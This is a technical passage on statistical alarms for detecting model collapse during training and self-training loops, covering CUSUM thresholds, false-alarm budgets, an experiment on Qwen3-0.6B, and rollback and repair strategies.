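The simplest rule is a fixed ratio, such as Zhang's alarm, which sounds when entropy halves. This rule needs no healthy runs for comparison, but it doesn't account for how much a signal normally varies. When Wang trained with an excessive learning rate, centred RankMe fell by only 0.6 to 2 per cent while perplexity roughly doubled. That fall was large compared with the differences between healthy runs, but an alarm set to sound when RankMe halved would have missed it.

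A three-standard-deviation limit triggers an alarm when any one of those differences is more than three standard deviations in either direction. For independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of one false alarm every 370 readings. At that rate, a healthy run with 60 checkpoints would have a 15 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Monitoring five independent signals would raise the chance to 56 per cent.

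The limit also treats each checkpoint separately, so it can miss a small shift that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence. For upward shifts it computes

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k), \qquad S_0=0,$$

and fires when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The slack $k$ is the amount of deviation that the rule forgives at each checkpoint. The sum never drops below zero, so a long healthy stretch cannot build up credit that would delay a later alarm. A second sum with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$ detects downward shifts.

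Take a slack of 0.5, a threshold of 4 and five deviations that gradually rise:

| Checkpoint | Deviation | Deviation minus slack | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The alarm fires at the fifth checkpoint. The three-standard-deviation limit stays silent throughout, because no deviation exceeds 2.1.

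*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the best slack as half the target shift, so the common default of 0.5 targets a lasting shift of one standard deviation. A fair comparison between CUSUM and the limit requires the same false-alarm rate for both. With independent, normal readings, a two-sided CUSUM needs a threshold of about 4.77 to give one false alarm per 370 checkpoints. The average number of checkpoints to an alarm is then approximately as follows:

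| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

CUSUM is much faster for small shifts, but the limit is slightly faster for a sudden, large one.

CUSUM has little time to accumulate evidence in a loop of only a few generations. The deviations must average more than 1.3 to pass a threshold of 4 within five checkpoints, and more than 1.8 to pass it within three. The software company JMP describes a "head start", which begins the sum above zero. In the example, starting at 2 gives sums of 1.7, 2.1, 3.0 and 4.3, so the alarm fires one checkpoint earlier. JMP cites 1982 calculations by Lucas and Crosier showing that a head start has little effect on false alarms while a process is healthy. But those calculations are averages over long runs, and in a five-generation loop the head start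 affects most of the run, so a monitor that uses a head start should include it when scoring the healthy runs.

### Why checkpoints of one run are not independent samples

Consecutive checkpoints share almost all of their weights, so if a run's effective rank is slightly high at one checkpoint, it will probably be high at the next. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 60 checkpoints estimate the average rank about as precisely as three independent readings would, and measuring more often doesn't remove this limitation.

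Healthy runs can also differ consistently from one another, and checkpoints from a single run can't show by how much. In Wang's test, centred RankMe was about 814.2 in one healthy run and 812.9 and 813.1 in the other two. The standard deviation used for calibration was only 0.5, so the first run was about 2.4 standard deviations above the average of the others from the start. After subtracting a slack of 0.5, this harmless offset adds 1.9 to the CUSUM at every checkpoint, and the sum passes 12 after seven checkpoints. Wang's thresholds were between 12 and 20, and the false alarm on this run came at the sixth checkpoint.

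Subtracting each run's starting value removes a constant offset. A monitor can also predict each reading from earlier ones and check for unusual prediction errors, which reduces the correlation between checkpoints. Neither adjustment increases the number of healthy runs, so Wang treats each run as a single observation.

### How many healthy runs a threshold needs

Each healthy run can be reduced to a single score, such as its highest CUSUM at any checkpoint. A new run triggers the alarm only if its own highest CUSUM exceeds the threshold, so this score accounts for repeated checking.

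Suppose there are $n$ healthy runs, and a new healthy run is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. The new run then has the highest score with probability $1/(n+1)$, or less if there can be ties. A threshold at the largest of the $n$ healthy scores therefore gives a false-alarm chance of at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the alarm threshold is the largest score from previous healthy runs, the chance of a false alarm on a new, comparable healthy run is at most one in three with two previous runs and 5 per cent with 19. The calculation doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed or that checkpoints are independent. With 39 healthy runs, using the second-largest score as the threshold also limits the chance to 5 per cent, and makes the threshold less dependent on one unusual run.

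The guarantee holds on average across possible sets of healthy runs. With a particular set of 19, the true false-alarm rate may be higher, and for about one such set in seven it exceeds 10 per cent.

Exchangeability also fails if the same runs set both the scale and the threshold. Each healthy run pulls the mean towards itself, so its deviations look smaller than a new run's would. One solution is to use separate groups of runs, such as five for the mean and standard deviation and 19 more for the threshold. If there are too few runs for that, a monitor can score each healthy run against the others, as Kakati did in an alarm audit on image encoders. This reduces the bias but gives no exact guarantee.

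Testing an alarm threshold on unseen healthy runs checks whether the assumptions behind it hold. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied alarms that stop a robot arm when it seems about to fail. They tuned one detector to give false alarms on 5 per cent of successful attempts, but its false-alarm rate on new attempts averaged 26.5 per cent.

Testing a threshold's false-alarm rate requires many unseen healthy runs. If three such runs raise no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 20 per cent takes 14 runs without an alarm, and showing that it is below 5 per cent takes 59.

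### One false-alarm budget for several signals

Monitoring more signals raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing five signals in both directions takes ten tests. If each test gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy runs, up to half of those runs could trigger at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate equally among the tests, so keeping the total at 5 per cent across ten tests limits each to 0.5 per cent. A test needs at least $1/0.005-1=199$ healthy runs to guarantee that rate. All ten tests can use the same 199 runs, but that is still far more than most projects could carry out.

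Using one threshold for all ten tests requires far fewer healthy runs than setting a separate threshold for each. The monitor records each healthy run's highest CUSUM across all tests and checkpoints, and the largest of these scores becomes the common threshold. Because each run contributes only one score, 19 runs are enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per run. However, the signals need comparable scales, or the noisiest one will set the threshold for all of them.

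*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an image generator that sometimes copies its training pictures. A detector scored each of the generator's 18 steps for signs of copying. Dividing a 5 per cent false-alarm budget among the steps required at least 359 ordinary examples, while the combined maximum required at least 19. Both methods caught more than 99 per cent of the copied pictures. The divided budget was stricter than necessary, producing false alarms on only about 2 per cent of ordinary pictures, whereas the combined maximum used nearly the whole budget (4.4 and 5.0 per cent with two different signals). The combined maximum also raised the alarm earlier, though the difference was clear for only one of the two signals.

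Dividing the false-alarm budget among tests wastes part of it because tests on related readings tend to raise false alarms on the same runs. This likely also applies to signals computed from the same spectrum. However, the result may be harder to use in training because 19 full training runs take far more computation than 19 generated pictures.

With only two healthy runs, neither method can achieve a false-alarm rate as low as 5 per cent. Wang simulated 12 independent signals, setting each threshold just high enough to avoid an alarm on two healthy series. At least one signal then gave a false alarm on 98.5 per cent of new healthy series. If each new series is exchangeable with the first two, each signal has a one-in-three chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is $1-(2/3)^{12}$, or about 99 per cent.

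### The shared-prefix test

Wang then tested such an alarm on real training runs of Qwen3-0.6B. To give the alarm a change to detect partway through training, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, saved the checkpoint, and continued from it in four different ways for another 600 steps. The first branch continued normal training, the second raised the learning rate 15-fold, the third trained repeatedly on eight examples, and the fourth switched to school maths problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Repeating this with three random seeds gave nine altered branches and three healthy ones.

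Wang measured five signals every ten steps: centred RankMe, the covariance effective rank, the number of directions holding 95 per cent of the variance, the anisotropy deficit and mean cosine similarity. Wang ran CUSUM on each signal in both directions, with a slack of 0.5, and counted the first of these ten tests to fire as the alarm. For each seed, the means, scales and thresholds came only from the healthy branches of the other two seeds. Wang compared this alarm with one on held-out loss, whose threshold was three standard deviations above the mean loss in those same two healthy branches.

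| Branch | Internal alarm, steps after the fork | Loss alarm, steps after the fork | Lead of the internal alarm for each seed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Switch to maths | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460 and 450 (all false alarms) | none | – |

The internal alarm detected all nine altered branches within 60 steps, whereas an alarm triggered only by a fall in centred RankMe missed all three branches with repeated examples. But the internal alarm went off before the loss alarm in only one of the nine branches, by one measurement interval. The two tied in two branches, and the loss alarm went off first in the other six.

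Held-out loss was hard to beat as an alarm because a fixed probe set of 31,000 tokens measures it very precisely. Its standard deviation in the healthy branches was about 0.01 nats, so a rise of 0.03 could trigger the alarm. The internal alarm has a long lead if failure is defined as a larger rise in loss. In the maths branches, it sounded at least 160 steps before loss reached 0.30 nats above the healthy branch, which happened 190 to 220 steps after the fork. But the 0.03-nat loss alarm sounded even earlier than the internal alarm, with no false alarms on the healthy branches.

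All three unseen healthy branches triggered the internal alarm. Wang later repeated the analysis using each signal's change since the fork, which removes constant offsets between runs. That eliminated one false alarm, but the other two came earlier than before, at 140 and 240 steps. The internal alarm also no longer gave an earlier warning than held-out loss in the one case where it had.

The maths branches raise a different problem because their training partly succeeded. Loss on maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98. An alarm can detect that rise, but only the person running the training can decide whether the improvement in maths justifies it.

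This test used one model with 0.6 billion parameters and no self-training loop. The damage began abruptly at the fork, whereas a loop may accumulate small changes over several generations, and CUSUM's advantage is more likely to appear when change is gradual. Wang also set the severity of the high-learning-rate and maths conditions by their effect on held-out loss, so neither could represent damage that doesn't show up in that loss. The result is strong evidence against assuming that internal signals give an earlier warning, but it doesn't show that they never could.

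### When an alarm pays

An alarm is useful if stopping bad runs early saves more than stopping good runs by mistake costs. Suppose a share $p$ of runs fail, the alarm catches a share $d$ of those failures, and it stops a share $f$ of healthy runs. Let $G$ be the saving from each catch and $C$ the cost of each false stop. Acting on the alarm pays when

$$p\,d\,G>(1-p)\,f\,C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f<\frac{p}{1-p}\,d\,\frac{G}{C}.$$

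If an alarm catches nine of the 10 failures in every 100 runs, and each catch saves twice as much as a false stop wastes, the catches save as much as 18 false stops waste. The alarm therefore gives a net saving only if it stops fewer than 18 of the 90 healthy runs, which is a false-alarm rate below 20 per cent.

This gives a way to decide how many healthy runs to collect. With two, the false-alarm rate could be one in three, which would cost 30 units per 100 monitored runs and produce a net loss of 12. Four healthy runs break even, and five give a gain of 3 units. With 19, the gain is 13.5 units, provided that the higher threshold doesn't reduce the number of failures caught. Going from five to 19 therefore adds 10.5 units per 100 monitored runs, so if the 14 extra healthy runs cost one unit each, the added gain covers their cost after about 133 monitored runs.

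Real alarms can have very different limits. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a rule that stopped a robot arm when it had made no progress for some time. After a false alarm, the scene had to be reset and the attempt restarted. Bu and colleagues used a rule that abandoned Walker2d runs with fast value growth. They chose the threshold that saved the most simulation steps on other runs, and counted each false stop as a loss of the full 80,000-step budget. The table applies the formula to both alarms, with the Walker2d limit calculated from the published counts and savings.

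| Alarm | Runs that fail | Failures caught | Saving per catch, relative to a false stop | Highest false-alarm rate that pays | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 90% | 2 | 20% | – |
| Robot arm (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | 14% | 88% | 0.07 | 1% | 7% |
| Walker2d (Bu and colleagues) | 48% | 71% | 0.53 | 35% | 18% |

The robot alarm caught nearly as many failures as the worked example, but using it was worse overall than never intervening. It usually sounded at about step 133 of 220, when most of the failed attempt was already over, so each catch saved little. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have been worth using only if it gave false alarms on no more than about 3 per cent of successful attempts. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds to minimise overall losses, the alarm never sounded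 on the test data in five of eight combinations of alarm and response. The Walker2d alarm had a higher false-alarm rate but was worth using because nearly half the runs diverged. It also saved steps on 21 new runs with a threshold fixed in advance.

A catch rate of 90 per cent may be optimistic early in training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and several forecasting methods on the first fifth of real training curves. None could reliably predict which runs would fail. They were given logged training curves and settings but not hidden states, so an alarm based on hidden states might do better. If the catch rate in the worked example dropped to 45 per cent, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would also halve, to 10 per cent.

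An internal alarm must also be worth adding to the loss alarm. Suppose that held-out loss catches eight of the ten failures just as early, and the internal alarm adds only the ninth. That catch saves 2 units, so the internal alarm is worth adding only if it causes no more than two additional false stops among the 90 healthy runs, or about 2.2 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate below that takes at least 45 healthy runs. An alarm that looks worthwhile compared with having no monitor may therefore be a poor addition to a loop that already tracks held-out loss.

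### A minimal protocol for short loops

Loops of about five generations leave little time to accumulate evidence and seldom have enough compute for 19 healthy runs, so the following protocol uses five healthy runs.

1. **Fix the measurements.** Before the loop starts, set aside a few hundred human-written texts and add examples of the rare inputs that the model must not lose. Fix the layer, give all token vectors equal length, and choose two or three signals to test in both directions. Centred RankMe and mean cosine similarity are reasonable choices.
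2. **Define visible failure.** State the rise in held-out loss that counts as failure, relative to healthy runs at the same generation. A perplexity 5 per cent above theirs is one possible definition.
3. **Collect five healthy loops.** Use the same model, settings and number of generations, with different seeds. If no healthy self-training runs are available, train on fresh human text instead.
4. **Measure within generations.** Read the internal signals and held-out loss before the loop begins and at several points in every generation, then subtract each run's starting values. Save the CUSUM values with each checkpoint so that they survive a restart.
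5. **Set the internal threshold.** Score each healthy loop against the other four, with a floor under the standard deviation. Record its highest CUSUM across all signals, directions and checkpoints, and use the largest of the five scores as the threshold.
6. **Set the loss threshold in the same way.** Compute an upward CUSUM for held-out loss and again use the largest healthy score. Each alarm then has a false-alarm chance of roughly one in six, or up to one in three if either can stop the loop.
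7. **Test on unseen healthy loops.** Run at least one more if possible, and report every false alarm along with the number of loops tested.
8. **Record the order.** For each monitored loop, note when the internal alarm sounded, when the loss alarm sounded and when visible failure began. Include an alarm that always fires at a fixed generation, to check that the measurements add something to the schedule.

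The rate of one in six is approximate, because the same five loops set both the scale and the threshold. Using loops trained on human text makes it even less reliable, because they would not show the fall in entropy that low-temperature sampling can cause. An alarm calibrated on them might therefore sound on a harmless self-training loop.

With only one or two healthy loops, the internal signals are still worth recording, but they shouldn't stop a run automatically. Held-out loss can serve as a provisional alarm because measuring it on different sets of human text shows how precise each reading is, although it doesn't show how much the loss varies between healthy loops.

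## What to do after an alarm

An alarm should first lead to checks for real damage, because a threshold set using five healthy loops still triggers an alarm on roughly one healthy loop in six. If the checks confirm damage, the safest response on present evidence is to return to a checkpoint from before held-out loss rose, then continue with less synthetic data. Repairing the damaged model sometimes works, but its internal signals can return to normal while its loss stays high.

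### Confirming the damage

Measuring the next few checkpoints with a second probe set, which has its own readings from the healthy runs, is more useful than running the same probe set through the same checkpoint again. That would only catch errors in the measuring code. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately collapsed small language models and measured their rank every ten steps. In two of the ten main runs, the rank dipped below the threshold for only one to three measurements and then recovered without treatment. They therefore treated a collapse as settled only if the median of ten measurements was still below the threshold at least 100 steps later.

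A measure of spread should accompany the effective rank, because a collapsed encoder can still have a high rank. When Sun and colleagues trained control models without a regulariser (a loss term that discourages collapse), the encoders ended with an effective rank of 69, compared with 53 in healthy models. But differences between inputs made up less than a millionth of the vectors' squared length, so the rank reflected little more than rounding errors.

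The next check is held-out loss, both overall and on the rare inputs set aside before the loop began, because an overall score can improve while one ability declines. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image model trained by self-distillation. The model's classification accuracy rose throughout training, but its ability to label the separate parts of a picture declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

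Someone should then read a small sample of outputs next to the reference model's answers to the same prompts. If a fault affects one output in twenty, a sample of sixty has a 95 per cent chance of including it. The sample should include several answers per prompt, since a loss of variety doesn't show in a single answer.

| Internal signal on repeat | Held-out loss and outputs | Response |
|---|---|---|
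| Back in its normal range | Normal | Continue, and record a false alarm |
| Still abnormal | Normal | Save the checkpoint, measure more often, and use more real text in the next generation if there is any |
| Normal or abnormal | Worse than in healthy runs | Roll back, then continue with a smaller synthetic share |
| Normal or abnormal | Worse again after the rollback | Stop, and keep the last sound checkpoint |

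This is a working rule, not a tested procedure. It puts the steps that cost least and are easiest to undo first.

### Rolling back

When training loss suddenly jumps, teams that train large models already distinguish temporary problems from lasting ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, found that narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can reduce test scores almost to chance. The Ling system skips the affected update, retries the data in later batches and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. The team behind another language model, *K2-V2* (2025), continued training through a narrow spike but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

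Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is enough after a one-off accident. In a self-training loop, however, the training recipe itself may be the cause, and repeating it from that checkpoint will probably repeat the damage. All five of Zhang's TinyStories runs without a limit on synthetic text failed, regardless of the random seed. A rollback therefore needs to be combined with a change in the training data. The texts generated since the checkpoint should also be discarded, because the model may already have been deteriorating when it wrote them.

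*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an example of changing the training data. Reinforcement learning on maths problems caused entropy to collapse in a model with 0.9 billion parameters, so the team alternated stages of maths and coding instead of continuing with maths alone.

Turgeman and Tirer prove a guarantee for any fixed share of real data, but it holds only in the long run, so theory doesn't give a safe minimum share.

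### Repairing a damaged model with real data

If no undamaged checkpoint is left, further training on real data may repair the model. Zhang tested this on four checkpoints from a single TinyStories run. Each repair used a mix of real stories and a fixed pool of synthetic ones. The table gives the perplexity after each repair.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real data, 400 steps | 2% real data, 800 steps | 10% real data, 1,600 steps |
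|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

Waiting beyond generation 4 made a small repair much less effective. With the smallest budget, final perplexity was more than twice as high when repair started at generation 8 as when it started at generation 4. With the largest budget the gap was only about 5 per cent, so in this run a late repair was still possible but needed a larger budget.

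The table supports acting before generation 6 when real data are scarce, but not acting as early as possible. Generation 2 recovered less well than generation 4 under all three budgets, and worst of all under the largest. With one seed, this could be chance or a real effect.

These results also don't show whether real data or longer training caused the repair, because both increased together. The three repairs used the equivalent of 2, 16 and 160 steps on purely real text (the real share multiplied by the number of steps), so the largest used 80 times as much real data as the smallest. The largest also took as many steps as a normal generation.

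Even then, the best repaired model had about three times the perplexity of models Zhang trained with a low share of synthetic text throughout. The repair mixture was still 90 per cent synthetic, so more real text might have narrowed the gap.

### Reducing the synthetic share

Zhang also built a controller that cuts the synthetic share automatically as entropy falls. Before generation $g$, it computes a trust value from the latest entropy $H_{g-1}$ and the starting entropy $H_0$:

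$$\tau_g=\max\!\left(0.2,\;\min\!\left(1,\;(H_{g-1}/H_0)^2\right)\right).$$

The controller multiplies the planned synthetic share by the trust value. If entropy has fallen to 70 per cent of its starting value, trust is 0.49, and a generation planned as fully synthetic becomes about half synthetic. Trust reaches its floor of 0.2 when entropy falls to about 45 per cent of its starting value.

Zhang tested whether the controller's timing mattered by comparing it with a version that shuffled its trust values at random and with two constant shares. The figures below are averages over five seeds on TinyStories.

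| Condition | Average synthetic share | Final entropy | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.89 | 0.32 | about 190 million |
| Constant share of 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.14 | 13.72 |
| Controller | 0.27 | 2.10 | 11.91 |
| Controller's schedule, shuffled | 0.29 | 2.06 | 11.56 |
| Constant share of 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.11 | 10.94 |

Every condition that limited synthetic data avoided collapse. The shuffled schedule, which no longer responded to entropy, did as well as the controller, within the variation between seeds. A constant share of 0.27 did slightly better than both. Using less synthetic data therefore explains the benefit, and the experiment did not show that responding to entropy added anything. The GPT-2 runs fit this explanation, since final perplexity was lowest with the controller, whose trust value settled at just over half.

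Zhang replies that the constant of 0.27 came from the controller's own average, which nobody would know in advance. The risk in TinyStories was also constantly high, and a cautious fixed share works well in that setting. If the quality of the data or feedback changed during training, a fixed share could become unsuitable or even dangerous, while a controller could adjust. That is a reasonable argument for testing the controller under changing conditions, which these experiments didn't do. A fair test would change the data quality partway through training and again compare the controller with its shuffled schedule.

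Zhang presents the method as needing no continued access to pristine real data beyond the fixed probe set, but with a synthetic share of 0.27, the other 73 per cent of the training mixture must be real text. Someone without that text cannot follow the schedule and may have to train on less data or stop.

### When further training does not help

Hofmann and Mäder tested whether a collapsed network can recover. They trained language models of 9 and 11 million parameters on real text, then weakened the skip connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. This made attention average the tokens together until their hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction. The last layer's stable rank fell from about 8 to below 1.5, and the loss rose almost to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

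They continued copies of the collapsed networks for 4,000 steps under different treatments. Recovery meant that the rank returned to half its healthy value.

| Cause of the collapse | Treatment | Networks whose rank recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened skip connection | Further training only | 0 of 8 |
| Weakened skip connection | An added loss term, in five versions | 0 of 8 for each |
| Weakened skip connection | Skip connection gradually restored to full strength | 8 of 8 |
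| Weakened skip connection | Restored at once to 60% | 8 of 8 |
| Weakened skip connection | Restored at once to 30% | 7 of 8 |
| Weakened skip connection | Restored at once to 10% | 2 of 8 |
| Weakened skip connection | Restored to 30% after 3,000 more steps | 1 of 8 |
| Learning rate 16 times as high for 200 steps | Return to the normal rate | 8 of 8 |
| Learning rate 32 times as high for 200 steps | Return to the normal rate | 0 of 8 |

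The loss terms rewarded the network for making its token vectors less alike. One of them still produced a gradient about 9 per cent as large as the main task's, however low the rank fell. It failed because it acted mainly on the layers nearest the input, and later layers averaged away the variety it restored there. To separate the tokens again, the network had to change the weights that determine which tokens it attends to. The main task gave those weights almost no gradient, because attending to different tokens makes no difference when they are all alike.

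Restoring the skip connection changed no weights, but it immediately let the gradient through, and the networks then recovered through training. The rank had collapsed at 2 to 3 per cent of the normal skip strength, but during gradual restoration the rank recovered only at 25 per cent or more.

Among the 24-layer networks, including a repeat with new seeds, 8 of 10 recovered when Hofmann and Mäder immediately restored the skip connection to 30 per cent. None of 30 attempts succeeded after a delay of 500 steps or more. These results are better evidence for acting early than Zhang's repairs, but Hofmann and Mäder did not identify what changes during the delay.

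Networks still performed worse than healthy ones after their rank recovered. After the skip connection was restored, their loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher. After the milder burst of high learning rate, it was 0.86 to 1.04 nats higher, or 2.4 to 2.8 times the perplexity. Rolling back to the checkpoint before the burst would have lost 200 steps of training, whereas 4,000 more steps did not remove the damage.

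None of these networks trained on its own output, and a self-training loop is unlikely to weaken a skip connection. The lesson that applies to self-training is to remove the cause before trying to correct its effects, which usually means changing the data. The experiment raises the possibility that the synthetic share must also fall well below the level at which damage began, but it can't confirm this or rule it out.

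### Loss terms that did repair

An added loss can repair milder damage. The image model in *DINOv3* was still learning when its local features deteriorated. After a million steps, the researchers added a loss that compares the similarities between patches, the small squares into which the model divides a picture:

$$\left\|X_SX_S^T-X_GX_G^T\right\|_F^2.$$

$X_S$ contains the current patch vectors, rescaled to length 1, and $X_G$ contains those from an earlier checkpoint. The vectors can move freely as long as the similarities between them stay the same. The damaged abilities improved markedly within 10,000 steps.

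The repair depended on having a sound checkpoint to imitate. Targets from step 100,000 or 200,000 worked about equally well, but a target from step 1,000,000 worked worse. *HERO* (2026), which describes a model for tissue images, also took its target from before the decline. However, the method's effects vary. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), a variant with a different reference model made a medium-sized network substantially better at matching corresponding patches, but did not consistently improve a larger one.

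Sun and colleagues had mixed results when they added their regulariser to seven nearly collapsed checkpoints. Compared with continued training without it, success rates on control tasks were 11 to 49 percentage points higher for four checkpoints, less than 2 points higher for one and about 2 points lower for two. Increasing the regulariser's strength did not reliably improve results. For one checkpoint, successive increases gave gains of 46, 33, 6, 52 and 5 points. The regulariser can strengthen weak directions, but it has no gradient when every input produces exactly the same vector.

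### The risk of training on the monitored signal

Adding effective rank or entropy to the training loss trains the model to improve that number by any available means. Sun and colleagues give an example from one training seed, comparing a healthy model with one whose penalty against collapse applied only to the encoder, not to the projector and predictor that follow it.

| Model | Encoder rank | Projector rank | Predictor rank |
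|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 21.1 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
| Penalty on the encoder only | 27.9 | 9.7 | 3.0 |

Monitoring only the encoder would have made the second model look healthier. Also applying the usual penalty to the projector did not help, and all three ranks then fell below 7.

Even a high rank at the layer of interest can come with worse performance. Among the image models of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, the regulariser that produced the highest effective rank, 248, gave an accuracy of 51.1 per cent. Another gave 55.0 per cent with a rank of 87.5. They describe effective rank as "a collapse diagnostic, not a quality score". (Their ranks need some caution, since the results list a rank of 164.5 for a model that the text describes as collapsed.)

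Spreading representations more evenly across directions may also be the wrong response to an alarm. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that doing so with a language model's embeddings lowered the model's performance after fine-tuning, while spreading them less evenly improved it.

Practitioners should keep the alarm signals out of the training loss, because training can improve a signal without repairing the model, and should judge any repair by held-out loss. Penalising one spectral measure and monitoring another offers little protection, because both are computed from the same spectrum. Choosing data or checkpoints by the signal carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

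### Regularisers used from the start

The case for using regularisers is much stronger before collapse than after it. When Sun and colleagues trained without their additional regulariser, five of ten runs collapsed and the other five deteriorated. With it, all ten stayed healthy, and average success on the control tasks after one epoch was 65 per cent, compared with 32 per cent without it.

This regulariser acts only while the encoder supplies less variety than the projector's output requires. With a similar penalty that never switched off, 11 of 15 runs across five strengths stayed normal, and failures occurred at both weak and strong settings. But all 15 runs with another permanent penalty stayed normal, so a penalty does not have to switch off to work.

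Giakoumoglou and colleagues also saw a regulariser restore a model's accuracy early in training. With the regulariser already in place, they let the targets adapt to the predictions, which normally makes collapse easier. Accuracy dropped and then recovered to 55.9 per cent, slightly above the standard version's 55.0 per cent.

These results come from image and control models, so a similar penalty may not protect a language model trained on its own text. Anyone who tries such a penalty should also use it in the healthy runs from which the alarm thresholds are set.
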